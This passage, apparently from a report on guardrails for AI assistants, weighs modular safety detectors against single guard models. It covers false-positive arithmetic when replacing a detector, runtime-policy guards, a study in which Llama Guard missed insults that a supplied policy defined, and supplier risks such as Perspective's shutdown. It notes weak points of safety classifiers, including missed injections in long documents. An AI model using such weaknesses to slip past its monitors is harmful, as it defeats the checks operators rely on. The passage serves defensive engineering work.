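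Finally, the shop has to retest the whole system, because the new detector's false alarms may overlap less with those of the other checks. Suppose the other checks block 3% of harmless requests and the old detector flagged 1%, half of which the others blocked anyway, so together they blocked 3.5%. If the new detector has the same 1% false positive rate but flags entirely different requests, the total rises to 4%. With 10,000 harmless requests a day, the shop would block 50 more of them.

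The shop can run both detectors side by side for a while, with only the old one blocking. This takes extra computation but lets the shop compare them on its own traffic.

To replace a single guard that covers every risk, the shop would have to match the new guard's categories to its own rules, reset every threshold and replay old cases of every kind. With PGuard, it would also have to do this whenever it changed the assistant's underlying model. Replacing a guard in the modular design still takes work, but most of it is limited to one risk.

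### Changing the rules without changing the model

Supporters of a single guard can reply that operators change their rules far more often than their detectors. If the guard takes its policy at run time, as OpenGuardrails and gpt-oss-safeguard do, an operator can add a rule by writing a sentence, without a new expert or router. This requires no retraining, so it doesn't cause forgetting. Granite Guardian works this way too, and it checks each rule in a separate call, so the operator gets a verdict for each rule, much like the log of a modular system.

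The reply is convincing for small changes, such as banning a new topic, but it depends on the guard following the policy it receives, which some guards don't do reliably. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard and a general Llama 4 model the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard frequently missed targeted insults, profanity and graphic media even where the policy defined them explicitly, and it labelled some nudity as safe. The general model, which belongs to the same family but has no special safety training, applied the policy on insults correctly. A guard trained on one definition of harm can apparently keep applying it when the operator supplies another.

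Guards built to follow written policies may do better, but the shop still has to test each new rule on examples. If the guard receives all the rules in one prompt, the shop should also repeat some old tests, because a new rule may affect verdicts on the existing ones. Editing the rules also won't fix every weakness. For example, a clearer definition of injection may not help a guard that is bad at spotting injections in long documents.

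### Depending on a supplier

An operator that buys specialist detectors from several companies instead of one still runs the risk that a small supplier will change owners. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, according to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*, which cites the buyer's press release. Protect AI's technology is now part of Prisma AIRS, a commercial security platform with no published source code or prices. Protect AI's open-source LLM Guard became read-only about a year after the purchase, though the timing doesn't prove that the purchase caused this.

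Operators can at least keep running LLM Guard because they have the code and models, but Perspective users will lose the service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says it will end on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for customers who need to move. In 2021, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* had built it into their comment systems.

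Both examples are specialist products, so a modular design doesn't by itself protect an operator from losing a supplier. A modular design does limit the loss to one kind of check, if the operator has kept its own thresholds, test cases and records of past verdicts. An operator that gets its runtime, detectors and logs from one company would have to replace all three at once, and might lose the old records it needs to test the replacement.

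Hartmann and colleagues, who are outside researchers, published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A publisher could run a new detector on the same texts and see where the scores differ. People would still need to judge the disagreements, because a detector that matched Perspective perfectly would also repeat its mistakes.
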